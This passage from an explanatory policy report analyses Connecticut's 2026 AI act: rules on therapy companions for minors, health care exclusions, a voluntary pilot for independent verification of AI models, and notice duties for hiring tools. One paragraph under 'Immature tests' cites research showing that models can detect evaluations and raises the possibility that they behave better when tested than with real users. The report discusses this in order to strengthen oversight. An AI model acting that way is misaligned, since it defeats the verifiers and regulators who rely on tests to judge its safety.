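A company could offer teenagers with anxiety an app for daily conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to recognize and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. If the app remembers earlier sessions, it is probably an AI companion under the act. A 15-year-old could use it without a referral, and the company would not need a clinical trial or state approval.

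The company must show the required statement every time she begins a conversation, not just when she signs up. It should also avoid advertising the app as "your AI therapist". If she has a human therapist, the company must let that person read about the app's limits and privacy policies, but it does not have to share her conversations with them. If she has no therapist, section 6 does not require her to find one.

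The app must also follow the other rules for minors, which could interfere with treatment. Therapists often ask patients to practice every day, but section 6 restricts reminding users to turn to a companion for emotional support or suggesting that they return often. The company could answer that the restriction covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction", and that its reminders are intended to treat anxiety. That argument would be stronger if the reminders stopped when treatment ended.

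A general chatbot does not meet the first condition because it is not designed to deliver mental health services, and a disclaimer cannot change that. If a 16-year-old asks it to treat her panic disorder with weekly sessions, the operator's safeguards should prevent it from agreeing. The chatbot can still explain what a panic attack is and suggest that she see a doctor or school counselor.

Many requests are hard to classify. The Act defines a mental health service as one that an operator provides to improve or stabilize "a patient's psychiatric disability". Helping a nervous student breathe slowly before an exam would not normally fit that description. But the definition also lists counseling, peer support and crisis intervention, which could cover a sympathetic conversation. The narrower reading is better because these examples illustrate the main definition and should not extend it to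 ordinary nerves. A cautious operator may still block more than the law requires.

Crisis intervention is the hardest case. If a teenager says she wants to kill herself, the suicide protocol requires the companion to refer her to help. If it then keeps talking to calm her, the operator might worry that it is offering crisis intervention. Ending the conversation after giving her a phone number would be legally safer, but could leave her alone at a dangerous moment.

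These conditions do not apply to adults. A company can offer adults a therapy companion under the Act without using clinical best practices, as long as it follows the general rules on crisis protocols and disclosure. A therapy chatbot that does not retain information between conversations may not count as an AI companion, in which case those general rules would not apply to it either.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

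Some chatbots built for treatment have reduced symptoms in trials. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a program called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the rest waited. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. The waiting group improved less.

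These are large improvements, but the trial compared Therabot with no treatment, so it does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. The researchers also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in if one was unsafe. A commercial app might not have this oversight.

In an older trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2017) gave 70 people aged 18 to 28 either a scripted chatbot called Woebot or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, but anxiety had fallen by similar amounts in both. Li and colleagues (2023) combined results from several randomized trials and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They did not find a significant improvement in overall well-being.

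The evidence supports Connecticut's distinction between chatbots designed for treatment and general ones, since these trials tested programs built to improve mental health. It gives less support for use by minors, because neither the Therabot nor the Woebot trial included anyone under 18. Even Therabot would probably have failed the April version's test, both for this reason and because its developers helped run its trial, so the data were not independent. The legislature had a practical reason to relax the requirement, since few if any products could have met it, but it could have required some testing on teenagers instead of none.

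### The health care exclusions

A hospital's or app maker's product is exempt from all the companion rules, including the suicide protocol, if it fits either of two health care exclusions. Senator Maroney's second amendment introduced both exclusions.

The first exemption covers a chatbot that is used only for certain business purposes and that the company does not market to consumers as a companion. Those purposes include "assisting or supporting patient or resident care services in a facility". A hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions about meals, tests and discharge would qualify, even if it has a name and a friendly manner.

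This exclusion became broader during the final revisions. The bill's second amendment denied it to any chatbot that sustained a relationship and produced responses likely to create emotional attachment. Under the final text, the exclusion depends only on the chatbot's uses and how the company markets it to consumers. If a nursing home bought a chatbot that talks to lonely residents every evening, the maker could argue that conversation is part of resident care and that the company markets the product to nursing homes, not to consumers. If a court agreed, some of the people most likely to become attached to a chatbot would have no protection under these rules.

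The words "in a facility" also limit the exclusion. If the hospital lets patients keep using its chatbot at home, it may have to rely on the second exclusion, which covers systems used solely for health education, clinical support, medication reminders, disease management or other support for treatment. Such a system must not:

- present itself as a human being;
- use anthropomorphic (human-like) features;
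- be designed to meet a user's social or emotional needs.

An app that reminds people with diabetes to take insulin and answers questions about blood sugar could meet these conditions. It might lose the exclusion if the maker added a cartoon nurse who asked about the user's day. The Act does not define anthropomorphic features, so the safest design has no face, personal name or expressions of feeling. The maker should also test how the app responds when users change the subject, because the exclusion covers only systems used "solely" for the listed purposes.

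A conversational therapy app will rarely qualify for the first exclusion because it treats emotional distress. It is also unlikely to qualify for the separate exclusion for narrow tools because of that exclusion's limit on mental health tools. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this limit especially notable.

### AI therapy laws in other states

Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. All three protect adults as well as minors.

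| | Connecticut, section 6 | Illinois, House Bill 1806 | Nevada, Assembly Bill 406 | Utah, House Bill 452 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users protected | Minors | All ages | All ages | All ages |
| Therapy by a chatbot alone | Allowed on conditions | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed with disclosures |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $5,000 if willful | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI systems programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, or claiming that their systems can do it.

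Utah's approach is closer to Connecticut's. Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a user first gains access, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. It also restricts advertising in these conversations and generally prohibits companies from selling or sharing what users write. Section 6 of Connecticut's act requires only that a minor can read the privacy policy. It does not limit what the policy allows, though the state's data privacy law may set separate limits.

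A ban prevents companies from selling untested treatment, but it also keeps useful programs from people who cannot find or afford a therapist. Connecticut's approach preserves that access for minors, but it trusts developers to judge their own methods. Utah's privacy rule would have been a sensible addition, since it protects users without preventing treatment.

Other states have considered stricter rules. Vermont's Senate advanced a bill in May 2026 that would reserve diagnoses and therapeutic decisions for licensed professionals, according to HMP Global's *Vermont Bill Would Limit AI in Mental Health Care* (2026). In Colorado, a Senate committee approved a bill to preserve access to human therapists, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Passes Committee*.

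### Support for health care AI

Section 32 allows the state Comptroller, until June 30, 2027, to help oversee a competition on using AI to improve health and reduce health inequalities. The Comptroller may give competitors relevant data, but must follow HIPAA and standards for removing identifying details. Each competitor must first agree in writing not to try to identify anyone, not to sell, transfer or license the data, and to use the data only for the competition and as the Comptroller's office expressly authorizes.

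These safeguards address part of the hospitals' objection to the abandoned program, whose text did not include such an agreement. But section 32 does not require patients' consent or require competitors to delete the data afterward, and it does not specify whether a competitor may sell a model trained on the data. The office could settle these questions in the agreement. It is unconfirmed whether the competition had begun by early December 2026.

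Section 16 provides for a study of a statewide research collaborative in which health care providers would develop AI while protecting patients' privacy. For example, hospitals might train a shared model without moving their records to a central database. The study will happen only if a legislative leader asks the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering to appoint a fellow. The fellows are unpaid, have five other subjects to cover and must report by January 1, 2027, so they are unlikely to produce a detailed plan.

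The sandbox in section 3 could eventually matter more. The commissioners of public health and insurance must help plan it, so health care companies could benefit, but the legislature would first have to pass another law.

### The insurance bill that did not pass

Senate Bill 342 dealt directly with insurers' use of AI. Its original rule would have barred health insurers from using software to automatically deny or "downcode" claims without review by a clinical peer (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). An insurer downcodes a claim when it changes the billing code to one for a simpler or cheaper service, such as a routine visit instead of a complex one, and pays the provider less.

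In *Healthcare Bill Rekindles Cost Concerns*, the business association CBIA objected to the ban and other parts of the bill. On May 5, 2026, the Senate replaced the bill with a much weaker version. That version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Health Coverage* (2026), would have let insurers continue to deny claims automatically but required them to notify the provider within ten days and give a clinical reason. The provider would have had 60 days to appeal.

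The new version would not have required insurers to notify patients. It would have required yearly reports on how many claims were downcoded by software, but it did not clearly require figures on denials, which can leave a patient with the whole bill.

The Connecticut General Assembly's history of the bill ends on May 6, the last day of the session, when the bill reached the House calendar. The House did not vote on it. Orlando and Dube's list of the year's health laws has no heading on AI in clinical care or insurance, though a law can contain provisions that its heading does not mention. The *Tracker* from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that other states have begun to regulate AI in coverage decisions. Senator Saud Anwar, who raised the issue in 2024, was a sponsor of the failed bill.

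## Independent checking of AI models: the pilot program from October 2027

The pilot program runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031 and covers independent verification organizations, the private bodies that will check AI models against safety standards. Its rules are in section 47 of Public Act 26-100, which replaced section 33 of the Act. The House added the new version to House Bill 5222 on May 5, 2026, four days after passing Senate Bill 5, and the Senate approved that bill the same day, 35 to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy* (2026).

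### How an organization joins

Under the text now in force, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the program works as follows:

1. A private body applies to the Department of Consumer Protection and names the harms and risks it wants to check.
2. For each risk, it proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target, and identifies the data behind the target.
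3. It describes its testing methods, the qualifications of its staff, and its policies for staying independent and avoiding conflicts of interest.
4. The department approves at most five organizations.
5. Developers may then ask one of them to verify a model.
6. The organization reassesses a verified model after any material change, such as new training data or a new use, and suspends the verification if necessary.

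For example, an organization might offer to check whether chatbots give dangerous advice about home repairs. It could propose that such advice must be rare, use a set of test questions to measure how often chatbots give it, and set a target of no more than one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions.

The enacted text requires each organization to share data with the department and send it a yearly report, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research says the reports go to the Attorney General. Organizations must also require developers to take part in a way that is "transparent to the public", but the section doesn't specify what they have to publish.

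The original section 33 would have required the department to sign a memorandum of understanding with each organization, defining the harms the organization checked for and setting minimum standards for its audits. The new version has no memorandum, so each organization describes the scope of its checks in its application and sets the minimum standards itself. The department can still demand more information or reject an application, but it has no agreement in which to negotiate stricter terms.

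The section gives the department no criteria for choosing among applicants and does not require it to invite public comment. It does not define an AI model, so the program could cover a small medical tool as well as a large general chatbot. The department must run the program "within available appropriations", so the legislature has not promised extra money for it.

### Suspension, evaluation and the end of the pilot

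The Commissioner of Consumer Protection may suspend or revoke an organization's approval for any of these reasons:

- its verification process is ineffective or misleading;
- it has broken the program's requirements;
- it is not an independent third party;
- a model it verified has caused the type of harm it was supposed to prevent, and this reflects a material deficiency in its methods;
- its continued participation would not be in the public interest.

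A single accident is therefore not enough under the fourth ground. The test may have been sound if a verified chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a million, but the organization should probably have found the problem if the chatbot gives dangerous answers whenever a user misspells a word. The last ground gives the commissioner wide discretion.

The department must work with the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot and recommend legislation by December 31, 2028. The evaluation must cover similar laws in other states and recommend ways for states to recognize each other's verifications where that would be useful. The institute must report the results to the legislature by January 31, 2029.

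Legislators delayed the program's start by three months and its end by nine, but left the evaluation date unchanged. The department therefore has 15 months to evaluate instead of 18, and will spend the first of those months reading applications. If it takes six months to approve organizations and they take three more to verify their first models, the evaluation will cover six months of actual use. It could show how many companies joined and what the checks cost, but it would be unlikely to show whether verification prevented injuries, because serious injuries are rare and the companies that volunteer may be more careful than the rest.

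### No developer has to take part

Verification is voluntary. Section 47 applies to developers who seek it, and nothing in that section or the original section 33 prevents anyone from selling or using an unverified model. Some accounts incorrectly describe verification as compulsory. The website Tech Jack Solutions called the program the first in any state "requiring independent third-party verification of AI models" and described it as a checkpoint before a product reaches the market. Another of its articles told employers they "must use certified models" in hiring.

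Holland & Knight mistakenly listed the dropped safe harbor program as part of the Act and told clients that its participants would be presumed to comply with consumer protection and privacy law. Verification under the pilot program does not create that presumption.

Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reported that companies could earn "seals of approval". An organization could let its clients display a seal, but section 47 does not create an official one.

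### What a verified developer gains

The only legal benefit in section 47 is that a developer sued for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model can tell the jury that an approved organization had verified the model. The harm must fall within the scope that the state approved for that verification. The jury can give the evidence as much or as little weight as it likes.

In any enforcement action by the Attorney General or a state agency, verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption, inference or defense. Read literally, this rule would even stop a company from offering its certificate as evidence if the Attorney General accused it of lying about being verified, though a court would probably avoid that result.

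A developer loses the benefit if it acted willfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misrepresented information to the organization, or failed to make a correction that the organization required. The section is poorly drafted because it provides that the evidence rules "shall not apply" to such a developer, and those rules include the ban on using verification against the state. Read literally, the clause would exempt a reckless developer from the ban. The Office of Legislative Research reads it as making the evidence inadmissible, which is clearly what legislators intended.

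### An example: bad advice and a house fire

Suppose the organization described above verifies a company's home repair chatbot in May 2028. In the test, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 2,000, half the target rate. That October, a homeowner asks how to replace an outlet in a house with aluminum wiring. The chatbot recommends an outlet made only for copper wiring, the connection overheats, and a fire burns her hands and causes $150,000 in damage. She sues the company for negligence.

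The company can show the jury its verification, because the suit is over injury and property damage, and the verification covered dangerous repair advice. It will argue that passing an independent test shows reasonable care. She can reply that the test had almost no questions about aluminum wiring, or that the company had received complaints about similar answers. She can also point out that an error rate of one in 2,000 means about 200 dangerous answers a year if people ask the chatbot 400,000 repair questions in that time.

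Small changes in the facts would lead to different results:

| Change in the facts | Can the company use its verification? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| The organization had checked only data privacy | No |
| She wants only a refund of her subscription | No |
| The company had hidden the complaints from the organization | No |
| The organization had required a fix that the company never made | No |
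| The Attorney General sues instead | No |

The new rule may help the developer less than it appears to. Courts already let juries consider whether a company followed industry standards, so the developer could probably have introduced an independent test without the rule. The rule makes it more certain that the judge will allow the evidence, but does not guarantee it. The plaintiff's lawyer can allege that the company was reckless, and the judge may have to consider that allegation before the jury hears about the verification.

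A company based in another state can usually move a suit of this size to federal court. Federal courts apply their own rules of evidence, so Connecticut's rules might not govern the question there.

The rule also fits poorly with one of the pilot's stated purposes, preventing data privacy harms, because a developer that passes a privacy check cannot use the result in a lawsuit over privacy. Operators of AI companions probably have the most to gain, because families have already sued several of them over deaths and injuries.

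### From regulatory markets to Fathom

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. An early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), proposed that licensed private regulators compete to oversee companies. Their later article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), describes two problems the proposal is meant to solve. The first, a technical deficit, is that governments lack the knowledge to turn broad goals into workable rules for AI. The second, a democratic deficit, arises when the rules are left to industry, because companies then make decisions about values that the public should make, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation.

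Under their proposal, the government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and it audits them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better methods. A bank regulator, for instance, might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and tests how well the bank's AI systems are performing.

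Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a voluntary version of this approach. Its chief executive asked Connecticut legislators to include verification in Senate Bill 5. Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard should be separate. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI companies.

Fathom's announcement of Connecticut's program quotes Hadfield praising it as a working framework in which "government sets the safety outcomes". That describes her article better than it describes section 47, under which the applicant proposes the acceptable level of risk and the targets, and the department accepts or rejects the application. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* argued that private regulators would not compete on how well they protect the public, because each would have to achieve the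 same required outcomes to keep its license. In Connecticut, by contrast, two organizations could set different targets for the same risk, and a developer could choose the easier one.

### California's Senate Bill 813

Fathom also sponsored California's Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill's early versions offered developers much more than Connecticut does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the version of March 26, 2025 as providing "civil immunity" for harm caused by certified AI. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a milder version, under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had used reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

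Legislators later removed the presumption and moved the program from the Attorney General to a proposed new commission, and then to the state's Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the final bill 67 to 6 on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it.

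Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9 along with Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. In a statement published in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), Newsom called for sustained action by every level of government.

| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813, early version | SB 813, as enacted | Connecticut, section 47 |
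|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who sets the targets? | Government | Private body, within the Attorney General's minimum requirements | State agency identifies standards with working groups | Private body, with the department's approval |
| Legal benefit | Company meets its legal duty | Presumption of reasonable care | None stated | Evidence in some private suits |

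Connecticut's governor had signed House Bill 5222 three months before the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney called California's SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. Connecticut may also be the first to verify a model, because its program opens in October 2027, while California's agency has until January 1, 2028 to complete its first tasks. California's law is probably better designed, since its standards will come from a public process and its auditors will have to meet common rules on independence.

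### Other bills of 2026

Virginia acted before either state but only ordered a study. Its two chambers voted 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 for bills directing a legislative commission to consider a framework for verification organizations, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed them, according to Fathom (2026). A Fathom director told an Ohio House committee in March that House Bill 628 would create a voluntary framework, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026).

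Two proposals in Congress also include independent verification. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that mentions verification organizations by name (Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). The FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and hold them all to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. According to Fathom, both AI companies and their verifiers would be accountable for meeting it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model than Connecticut's pilot is, because a verifier could not attract clients by choosing an easier standard.

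### Expertise and speed

Connecticut has good reason to look for outside help. The Department of Consumer Protection also regulates real estate agents, plumbers and cannabis shops, and it is unlikely to hire many people who can test a large AI model. A specialized organization can hire these testers and spread the cost over clients in many states. When a new kind of failure appears, it can also change its test questions within a week, while the legislature meets for only part of each year.

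Senator Maroney, who sponsored the program, argues that technology changes faster than the state can regulate it and that the framework keeps up. Representative David Rutigliano, the senior House Republican on the General Law Committee, praised its "light regulatory touch". A pilot also lets the state try the idea without committing to anything after March 2031.

These advantages depend on the organizations being strict. A lenient check would be worse than none if it led juries and customers to trust an unsafe product.

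### Checkers paid by the companies they check

Section 47 doesn't specify who pays for verification. Developers presumably will, and they will also choose the organization that verifies their models. An organization that fails many models may lose clients to one that fails few. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later collapsed.

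*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a field experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

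Private auditing can therefore work, but the results depend on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the work. Connecticut requires applicants to have policies on conflicts of interest, and the commissioner can remove an organization that is not independent. But the section does not define "independent", prohibit an organization from selling other services to the same developer, or require the department to repeat any tests. Random rechecks would be the most useful addition, although the department would need money for them.

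*Both eyes open* (2023), a study that uses a mathematical model of regulatory markets, raises another danger, that AI companies could buy the start-ups that regulate them. In Connecticut, an organization bought by a client would presumably lose its approval, since it would no longer be an independent third party. The study recommends rewarding private regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior that they should have caught. Connecticut penalizes such failures through its fourth ground for suspension but offers no reward.

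Product safety testing offers a more encouraging precedent. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, began in the 1890s with the backing of insurers, who wanted strict tests because they paid for fire damage. Insurers could play the same role for AI by charging verified developers lower premiums, but section 47 does not require or arrange this.

### Immature tests

Verification depends on good tests, and AI models are difficult to test. Hadfield and Clark themselves write that the engineers who build a large language model cannot anticipate and test all the ways people might use it. An outside organization has the same problem and knows less about how the model works.

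Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish test conversations from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test could behave better during it than it does with customers. The study did not show that models were doing this, but the possibility gives verifiers a reason to examine records of ordinary use as well as test results.

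Section 47 partly deals with these problems by requiring measurable targets, continued monitoring and reassessment after material changes. These requirements will be easier to meet for a narrow product, such as an app that answers questions about medication doses, than for a general chatbot. If the department wants useful results by the end of 2028, it should favor applicants that plan to check narrow products.

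### Weak incentives to join

A developer that joins must pay for testing, let outsiders examine its model and repeat parts of the process after material changes. Joining also creates a record that could hurt the developer. If the organization demands a correction and the developer delays, an injured user's lawyer may ask for the correspondence to show that the developer knew about the danger. In return, the developer gets a limited benefit in some lawsuits and perhaps a better reputation.

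Careful companies may still join, particularly if large customers start asking for verification, but the companies most in need of checking are the least likely to volunteer. Hadfield and Clark avoided this problem by making participation compulsory, and *Both eyes open* assumes a government strong enough to make every company work with a regulator. Their arguments therefore give only limited support to a voluntary program.

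A stronger incentive, such as the presumption in California's early bill, would have been premature. Injured people would have found it harder to win cases against companies whose models had passed tests that nobody had yet shown to be reliable. A modest benefit is appropriate for a pilot, even if few companies take part as a result.

### The plan for a regulatory sandbox

Starting July 1, 2027, Section 3 of the Act requires the Commissioner of Economic and Community Development to plan a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies could temporarily test new AI products under "reduced licensure, regulatory and other legal requirements". For example, a start-up might test software that recommends insurance policies to a few hundred customers without first getting every license a human agent needs.

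The sandbox cannot open until legislators pass another law, and the commissioner must submit recommendations for that law by January 1, 2028. According to Freshfields, the idea follows a program in Texas. The commissioner must also contact sandbox programs in other states to find out whether they could form a joint program, which might let a company test a product in several states at once.

The Act does not limit which state laws the plan may propose to relax. The commissioner must consult the officials responsible for banking, administrative services, public health and insurance, but need not consult the Attorney General or the Department of Consumer Protection, who know most about complaints from customers. The plan could require companies to tell customers about the test, compensate anyone harmed and have a product verified before it enters the sandbox, but the Act does not require these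 protections or connect the sandbox to the verification pilot.

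## Automated tools in hiring, promotion and dismissal, from October 2027

Sections 7 to 14 of the Act cover software that helps employers make decisions about workers and job applicants. From October 1, 2027, employers must notify people before using such a tool to make a decision about them. The Act does not require employers to test a tool for bias, explain a decision or have a person review it. A separate rule, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of such a tool as a defense to a discrimination complaint.

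### Which tools and decisions are covered

The Act covers an employment decision tool only if its output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, is a "substantial factor" in the decision, meaning that it "meaningfully alters the outcome" for someone in the state. The Act excludes ordinary spreadsheets, for example, but not a spreadsheet that adds up applicants' points and materially influences who gets an interview.

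Whether a tool is a substantial factor depends on what would have happened without it. If a recruiter reads only the 50 résumés that a program ranks highest, the program clearly alters the outcome for some of the other applicants. It probably doesn't if she reads every résumé and chooses before looking at the scores. The test is harder to apply when she looks at the scores and résumés together and cannot say which persuaded her. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), a separate bill from the labor committee, would have avoided this problem by covering any process that "assists in making" a decision.

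The Act covers decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, renewal of employment, selection for training, and the terms of employment. It excludes minor changes to a worker's tasks or hours, and decisions about workplace safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. It also excludes systems whose use is incidental to a decision, such as a calendar program that books interviews.

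The exclusion for productivity monitoring could cause disputes. Suppose a warehouse uses software to count the packages each worker handles, then dismisses the ten workers with the lowest counts. The employer could argue that the dismissals were decisions about productivity monitoring and needed no notice. A court should reject that argument, because the exclusion makes more sense as covering decisions about how to monitor people. Otherwise, employers could avoid the rules on dismissal by basing dismissals on monitoring data.

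Sections 7 to 12 have no exemption for small employers. The law firm Proskauer tells clients that the rules also cover employers that accept applications from Connecticut residents. That reading may be too broad, because the notice is for an "applicant for employment in the state", which could exclude a Connecticut resident applying for an office job in New York.

### What employers and developers must do

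Suppose an insurer in Hartford advertises for a claims adjuster in early 2028 and receives 400 applications. It buys a new program, RankFit, to score the résumés, and its recruiter reads only the 100 with the highest scores. Section 10 requires a written notice with six items, which the insurer could provide as follows:

| Required item | The insurer's notice |
|---|---|
| That the employer has deployed a tool | We use software to rank applications. |
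| The tool's purpose and the nature of the decision | The ranking determines which applicants our recruiter considers for the job of claims adjuster. |
| The tool's trade name | RankFit |
| The categories of personal data and how the tool assesses them | RankFit compares your education, work history and licenses with the job description. |
| The sources of the data | Your résumé and application form |
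| Contact information for the employer | The hiring office's email address and telephone number |

The insurer must give the notice before the decision. Since the ranking effectively rejects 300 people, it should do so before it runs the program, most easily on the application page. The insurer does not have to tell applicants their scores, the cutoff or the results of any test for bias. Applicants have no right to opt out of the ranking.

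Section 9 also requires a disclosure for tools meant to interact with people, such as a chatbot that interviews applicants. The employer must make sure these people are told in plain language that they are dealing with such a tool, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. RankFit does not interact with people, so only the section 10 notice applies to it.

RankFit's developer must give the insurer all the information it needs for these notices. Developers have this duty only if their tool was, for example, marketed, configured, sold or licensed to influence employment decisions. If a restaurant manager pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks it to choose the best three, the restaurant may have to notify the applicants, but the chatbot company probably doesn't have to give the restaurant any information. The manager would have to work out how the chatbot assessed the data,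 which even its developer might find hard to explain.

A developer can also take over an employer's duties through a binding contract that clearly identifies which duties it is assuming. This could help small employers, since one developer can write a standard notice for thousands of customers.

### Trade secrets and the cure period

Employers and developers do not have to disclose trade secrets or other legally protected information. If they withhold information for this reason, they must tell the person who would otherwise have received it and explain the basis for withholding it. How the tool assesses personal data is the information most likely to be withheld and the information an applicant would most like to have.

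The rule works less well when the developer withholds information from the employer. RankFit's developer must tell the insurer that it is withholding information, but the applicants may never find out. The insurer could argue that it isn't withholding anything, because it never had the information. A careful employer would pass the developer's explanation on to applicants anyway.

For violations of the notice rules through December 31, 2027, the Attorney General may issue a notice of violation if the violation can be cured, and may sue if the employer or developer does not correct it within 60 days. Workforce Bulletin says the Attorney General "will" offer employers this opportunity, but the Act uses "may". The notice rules start in October 2027, so the opportunity to cure covers only three months of violations.

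Some violations may be impossible to cure. An employer can correct its application page within 60 days, but it cannot give notice before a decision it has already made. It could reopen the decision and reconsider the applicants, though this would be difficult if the person it hired had started work.

### Tools already in use before October 2027

It is unclear whether an employer must give notices about a tool it was already using before October 1, 2027. The duties apply to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after that date, and the Act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* and most other summaries repeat the date requirement without resolving the question.

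If the insurer had started using RankFit in 2025, it could argue that it deployed the program that year and has not deployed it since. The Attorney General could answer that section 10 covers deploying a tool to generate an output for a decision about "an employee or applicant", so the insurer deploys RankFit each time it uses the program to rank a new group of applicants.

The Attorney General's reading is better. The delay until October 2027 gives employers time to prepare, and it would be odd if buying a tool early let them avoid the rules permanently. But "put into use" often means starting to use something, so a court could disagree. Employers would be unwise to rely on this exemption, because vendors often update their software, and a major new version might count as a new deployment.

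### Discrimination complaints since October 2026

Sections 13 and 14 amend Connecticut's employment discrimination law. An employer's use of an employment decision tool is no defense to a complaint that the employer discriminated because of race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation or another protected characteristic. Workers bring these complaints to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities.

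The rule probably does little more than stop employers from arguing that nobody at the company discriminated because a neutral program made the choice. An employer can still give a legitimate reason for rejecting someone, such as the lack of a required license.

The commission or a court may also consider evidence of "anti-bias testing" or similar efforts to avoid discrimination. It can look at the tests' quality, effectiveness, recency, scope and results, and how the employer responded to them. This gives employers a reason to test, but sections 13 and 14 do not require them to.

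The amendments mention employers but not the employment agencies and labor organizations covered by neighboring clauses. A staffing agency would have a weak case if it argued that this omission lets it still blame its software, because the discrimination law never gave agencies that defense.

It is unconfirmed whether anyone had relied on the new provisions by early December 2026.

### Testing the résumé ranker

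Suppose that 240 of the Hartford insurer's 400 applicants are men and 160 are women. RankFit's top 100 contains 72 men and 28 women.

| | Applicants | In the top 100 | Selection rate | Compared with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 | 72 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 160 | 28 | 17.5% | 0.58 |

Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths, or 0.8, of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 0.58 of the men's. If RankFit treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

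A smaller gap would be harder to interpret. If the top 100 had contained 66 men and 34 women, the ratio would have been 0.77. That still fails the four-fifths test, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in six. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. An employer can also defend a test that affects one group more than another if the test measures something the job requires.

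Suppose a woman ranked 180th complains to the commission. She learned from the notice that the insurer used RankFit, but not where she ranked or how women did as a group. She will need a commission investigation or a lawsuit to get those figures.

If the insurer had tested RankFit on similar jobs a month earlier, found no gap and kept checking, the test would help its case. A two-year-old test by the vendor, using combined data from other employers, would help much less. The insurer would be in the worst position if it had found the 0.58 ratio itself and kept using the rankings. If it had instead stopped using RankFit and had a recruiter read all 400 résumés, its response to the same result would show that it took the problem seriously.

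The insurer could not easily repeat this test for age, because Connecticut generally prohibits employers from asking for an applicant's age, birth date or graduation dates on an initial application. The rule protects older applicants from discrimination, but it makes it harder to check whether software ranks them lower.

### Evidence of bias in hiring tools

Recent studies have found bias in some tools, though not always in the expected direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. For each of about 24,000 pairs, each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment with human employers had found a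 gap of 1.6 points.

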